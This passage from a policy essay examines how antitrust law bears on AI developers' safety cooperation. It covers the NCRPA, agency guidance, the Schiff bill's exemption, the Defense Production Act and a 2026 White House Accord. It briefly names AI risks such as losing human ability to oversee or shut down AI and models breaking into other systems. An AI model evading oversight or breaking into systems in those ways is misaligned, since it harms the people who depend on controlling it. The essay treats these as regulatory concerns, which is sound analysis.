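Whether a safety law favours large companies depends most on the threshold it sets and almost as much on its deadlines, so a strict law need not favour them and a lenient one may. In American merger cases, companies can normally go ahead if officials don't act in time. Congress could apply the same rule to models and allow a release after, say, 60 days unless the regulator gave reasons to stop it. A start-up could then plan its spending around a known date, and officials could not protect an incumbent simply by being slow.

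The government could also pay for more of the testing. The Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. A public institute that tested AI models free of charge would save a newcomer money and give cautious customers a result they could trust. The GDPR study suggests that the second benefit may be larger.

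Without licensing, a developer can hire whichever evaluator is most lenient. But if the government licenses very few evaluators, the largest developers might book most of the evaluators' time and leave everyone else waiting. To avoid both problems, the government would have to license enough evaluators and stop developers from choosing their own.

Safety and competition still conflict over how to treat companies behind the frontier. A threshold that moves with the frontier is best for competition, because those companies never have to pay for compliance. But their models can be dangerous too, as GLM-5.3's result in the Firefox test showed. To control a particular danger, lawmakers have to cover every developer whose models pose it, including small developers and those that give their models away. How much the rule protects the leaders then depends largely on the cost of testing for that danger.

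## Legal routes to safety cooperation

Congress has not passed a national safety law, so developers that want to cooperate on safety must either work within existing antitrust law or ask for an exception to it. Most such cooperation is probably already legal. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) expects that courts would uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports under the rule of reason, but company lawyers are still wary. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already released. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

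Pacing is the form of cooperation most likely to be illegal, and few of the available legal routes cover it:

| Route | Could it cover pacing? | Could states and customers still sue? | When could developers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research law | No | Yes, but for smaller damages | Now |
| Agency guidance | Only in part | Yes | Once officials write it |
| Business review letter | Perhaps, for one specific plan | Yes | Usually after some months |
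| Separate outside evaluators | Only pauses that each company chooses alone | Yes, but there may be no agreement to challenge | Now |
| The Schiff bill's exemption | Yes | Yes, but companies that prove a safety purpose win | Once Congress passes it |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Perhaps | Yes, but companies have a special defence | After some months |
| Law ordering a slowdown | Yes | Not over what the law orders | Once Congress passes it |

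### Tools that already exist

In 1984 Congress passed a law to reassure companies that feared antitrust suits over joint research, and in 1993 it extended the law to joint production. The law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing, in state as well as federal cases. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. That would cut the $180 million in the earlier example to $60 million.

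Felstead thinks the NCRPA would probably protect developers that designed safety tests together or exchanged technical measures of their models' reliability. Since 2004 the Act has also protected organisations that write technical standards, though not the companies that take part in them. The law is hard to abuse because it doesn't legalise anything that would fail the rule of reason.

A pause falls outside the NCRPA, which excludes agreements that restrict what the participants sell. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". Developers would then avoid the per se rule, but under the engineers' case they probably still could not defend a pause by citing its benefits to public safety.

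The NCRPA also suits planned projects better than emergencies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by supporters of the Schiff bill who had drafted an earlier proposal, points out that researchers often need to cooperate quickly and without a formal contract. For example, an engineer who finds a flaw affecting several companies' models wants to phone the other companies that day.

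Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC could make it easier to judge whether cooperation is lawful. Until December 2024, the agencies had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with "safety zones" where they presumed cooperation was lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three comparable, independent research efforts remained. If there were five frontier developers, two working together might have qualified for the research zone, but three would not have. The zones did not cover agreements that are illegal per se, so they would have done little to protect an agreement to pause development.

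The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into what should replace them, and RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other organisations asked for guidance on AI security. The agencies still had not issued any when the Schiff bill appeared in July.

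In its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority promised not to fine companies for an agreement they had discussed with it in advance, if the regulator had raised no concerns. For agreements on climate change, it also said it would count benefits to everyone in Britain, not only to the companies' customers. American officials could make similar promises about short safety pauses, though a later administration could withdraw them.

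Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a particular plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Felstead suspects that developers have not asked because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried than before. A favourable letter describes only what officials intend at the time and covers only the plan they saw. It therefore gives developers little protection, but it is also hard to abuse, particularly because the department publishes its replies.

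The antitrust agencies usually take months to reply to requests for guidance, which is too long for a company that has just found a dangerous flaw. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects affecting public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed, and they could do the same for AI.

Developers can avoid making an agreement with their competitors by using independent evaluators. Each developer hires an evaluator under its own contract and promises to hold back a model only if that model fails. In Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor scheme, by contrast, one company's failure stops the others. The evaluators can all use the same published tests, which gives the industry common standards and comparable results. They can also pass on warnings without naming the company. NASA has done this for aviation since 1976, removing the names from pilots'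 reports of near misses before sharing them.

This route is fast, but no developer can be sure that its rivals will also hold back a model that fails. Companies could also abuse it by passing information to each other through the evaluators. An evaluator who told one developer about another's planned March release would be helping them coordinate, whatever the contracts said. To prevent this, the contracts could ban evaluators from discussing prices and release dates with other developers and require them to publish their findings to everyone at once.

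### The Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* with two members of the House. They modelled it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the 2015 law, it "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws" for companies, for cybersecurity purposes, to exchange information about cyber threats or help one another deal with them. Because that law concerns threats to computer systems and their data, it would not clearly cover a warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

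The Schiff bill repeats the 2015 wording and applies it to two kinds of cooperation on AI. Companies could "provide or exchange information or assistance" about certain risks, including through joint testing. They could also agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks. Before agreeing to a delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were worried about and what they planned to restrict.

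The bill covers six risks:

- theft, distillation or dangerous use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or shut it down
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that could lead to any of these dangers
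- security weaknesses that could lead to any of them or benefit one of the four countries

The fifth item could cover an agreement to wait before using a new model for AI research, as Amodei has suggested.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to show that, more likely than not, it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such a risk. Only an insubstantial part of its conduct could serve any other purpose. Companies that received information would need controls to limit its use for anything else, such as planning their own products. The bill uses the 2015 statute's definition of antitrust law, which includes most state antitrust law, so the defence would usually work against state attorneys general too.

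These conditions would rule out a crude price-fixing scheme, but a sincere agreement could still do a lot of harm. Suppose several developers agreed to a delay that cost each subscriber $600 and prevented only $10 of harm. They would have a defence, because the defence depends on their purpose and not on whether the delay was worth the cost. If they proved that purpose, the attorney general could stop them only by showing that the delay was likely to increase overall risk.

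Congress has written stricter exemptions before. Under the Shipping Act of 1984, ocean carriers file their agreements with a federal commission and usually wait 45 days before acting on them. The commission can ask a court to block an agreement that would reduce competition and so make shipping unreasonably expensive. AI developers would only have to give notice before they acted, and their agreements could last indefinitely. The government would also keep the notice secret. Secrecy is reasonable because a notice might describe a dangerous flaw, but customers might never learn that an agreement existed.

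The bill may also reassure company lawyers less than its supporters hope. Defendants would have to prove their purpose in court, perhaps after years of handing over documents, so the exemption would help them win a lawsuit but not avoid one. Mixed motives would make that purpose harder to prove, and a plaintiff would quote Amodei's remark that companies can coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage.

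Supporters of the bill rely heavily on the example of distillation. A company that one developer has banned can open an account with another, so developers could defend themselves better by sharing details of suspicious accounts. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made the members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

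*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) suggests that their caution is reasonable. Dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said that the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was also illegal. AI developers that jointly refused to serve a suspected copier would be doing much the same thing.

The bill only partly addresses this problem. Its protection for sharing information excludes boycotts, price fixing and dividing markets, so developers could exchange warnings, but each would have to decide for itself whether to close an account. But those exclusions don't apply to the bill's provisions on delays and limits, so developers could notify the Justice Department and then agree to limit who may use their models. Such a limit might keep hostile users from getting dangerous capabilities, but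 it might also weaken the low-priced imitators that hold down the leaders' prices. A court would have to decide whether weakening those imitators was part of the plan or only a side effect.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before the dispute over pacing.

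### Orders and agreements under government control

A law that ordered developers to slow down would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired. Congress could require any kind of cooperation this way, including shared tests and incident reports. Passing the law would take time, and developers could influence its contents. The law also would not protect developers that privately agreed to go beyond it, for example by waiting 90 days when the law required 60.

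States can also order slowdowns, but they have to make the important decisions themselves. Until 1980, California required wine producers to set resale prices and punished wholesalers that undercut them. In the *Midcal* case that year, the Supreme Court held that this system violated the Sherman Act because the state enforced the prices without reviewing them. Developers could probably obey a limit that California set on the pace of AI development without antitrust risk, but they might have no protection if the state just enforced whatever limit they chose.

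Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to consult companies and approve voluntary agreements that help national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust suits. Felstead lists Section 708 as a subject for future research.

Section 708 has stronger safeguards than the Schiff bill. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the companies' meetings and keep records, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. That agreement took effect in August, five months after the president declared a national emergency.

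Protecting models from theft or preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks would fit the Act easily. Pacing would fit less easily, because governments have mostly used the Act to increase production, and the president would have to argue that slower AI progress helped national defence. This route would also give the president a lot of influence over which developers cooperated and on what terms. People who fear that a president might use AI to seize power would see this as a serious drawback.

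### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" the same day.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

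| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
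| Oversight | An independent committee of the company's board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord leaves open the possibility of making its promises law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

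The accord gives the companies no antitrust protection. News reports of its terms mention none, and Trump could not have granted it just by signing, because only Congress can create an exemption. He could use section 708, but that would require a written finding by the attorney general and a public procedure. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar situation in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940). Oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and they argued that federal officials had known of the plan and approved it. The Court held that this didn't matter, because Congress had set out a formal way to get immunity and the companies had not used it.

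The companies probably don't need protection from antitrust law for most of what they promised. Each can monitor its own models and hire its own auditor, and none of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI. The regular meetings carry more risk, especially as Nvidia supplies chips to several of the developers attending. A conversation about safety standards could easily turn to which developer was about to train a large model and how many chips it would need.

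Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). If he meant that they would punish rivals for breaking shared rules, that would be close to what the dress designers did. The accord itself relies on each company's own auditor and board, which is much safer.

### The dispute over an exemption

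AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors. The charge is stronger against a broad exemption than against the Schiff bill, which would require the companies to name a specific risk and prove that they were acting only to reduce it.

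Ferguson doubts the companies' sincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned why they wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption that would let them agree on limits among themselves. The two requests overlap, since a company that is obeying a legal limit on how fast it develops AI doesn't need an exemption. But a company might reasonably want both if it expected Congress to take years to regulate and thought the danger was too urgent to wait. One way to test its sincerity would be to offer an exemption that ended when regulation began, since a company that mainly wanted to control the terms of a slowdown would have little reason to accept.

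Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse, but they do not object to safety talks themselves. They propose a way to structure the talks as a stopgap until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel also opposed an exemption. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, with some help from guidance or business review letters. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another thought new technology could soon make a statute out of date, and that officials could correct guidance more easily. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that developers had already shown that their own incentives would not make AI safe. At least one was willing to consider an exemption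 for explicit coordination.

Supporters of the bill reply that guidance cannot protect companies from private plaintiffs or state law. The consumers' lawsuit over pacing shows that this concern is real. They also point to cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", but companies still weren't sure enough of their position, and Congress passed the exemption 20 months later. Just Security argues that the burden of proof, the notice requirement and the government's power to seek an injunction make abuse of the Schiff bill highly unlikely.

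The comparison with the 2015 cybersecurity law works well only for the Schiff bill's protection for sharing information. As Just Security acknowledges, the 2015 law may have clarified what was legal without changing it much, and this part of the bill would probably do the same. The bill's protection for delays would go much further than anything in the 2015 law, because it would allow agreements that courts might now condemn under the per se rule.

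The guidance that experts prefer would probably be enough for joint tests and warnings, which are mostly legal already, but not for pacing. Officials could promise not to sue over a pacing agreement, but they could not change the case law. An agreement among developers on a general slowdown would therefore require a new law, or a president willing to interpret the Defense Production Act broadly. A government order is safer for competition than an antitrust exemption because the government sets the limit, but an exemption would let companies respond faster to a danger that Congress had not foreseen.

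### Conditions that both sides accept

Supporters and critics disagree more about whether safety cooperation needs an antitrust exemption than about what acceptable cooperation would look like. Both want the companies to keep competing for customers and to keep prices and sales plans out of their safety discussions. They also want the cooperation to be narrow. The Schiff bill requires a named risk, and the panel's experts distinguished genuine safety work from a general agreement not to compete.

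They also agree that the companies should not be the only judges of their own plan. The bill would give the Justice Department notice and a chance to challenge it in court, while several of the experts would have developers ask the agencies for their views first. A public summary of each notice, with any dangerous details removed, would also let customers and states monitor the plan.

A time limit should also be acceptable to both sides. Felstead wants pauses to be temporary, and some critics prefer guidance partly because officials can withdraw it. The limit would work better on each agreement than on the exemption itself. For example, the 2015 cybersecurity law had an expiry date, and Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, which left companies unsure whether they could still share warnings.

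One of Just Security's examples could meet all of these conditions. An executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but only if their rivals did too. They could agree to the 90 days for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, publish the agreement, and let it expire after a year unless officials approved a renewal. A cap on monthly improvement would not meet the conditions, because it would not be tied to a particular danger.
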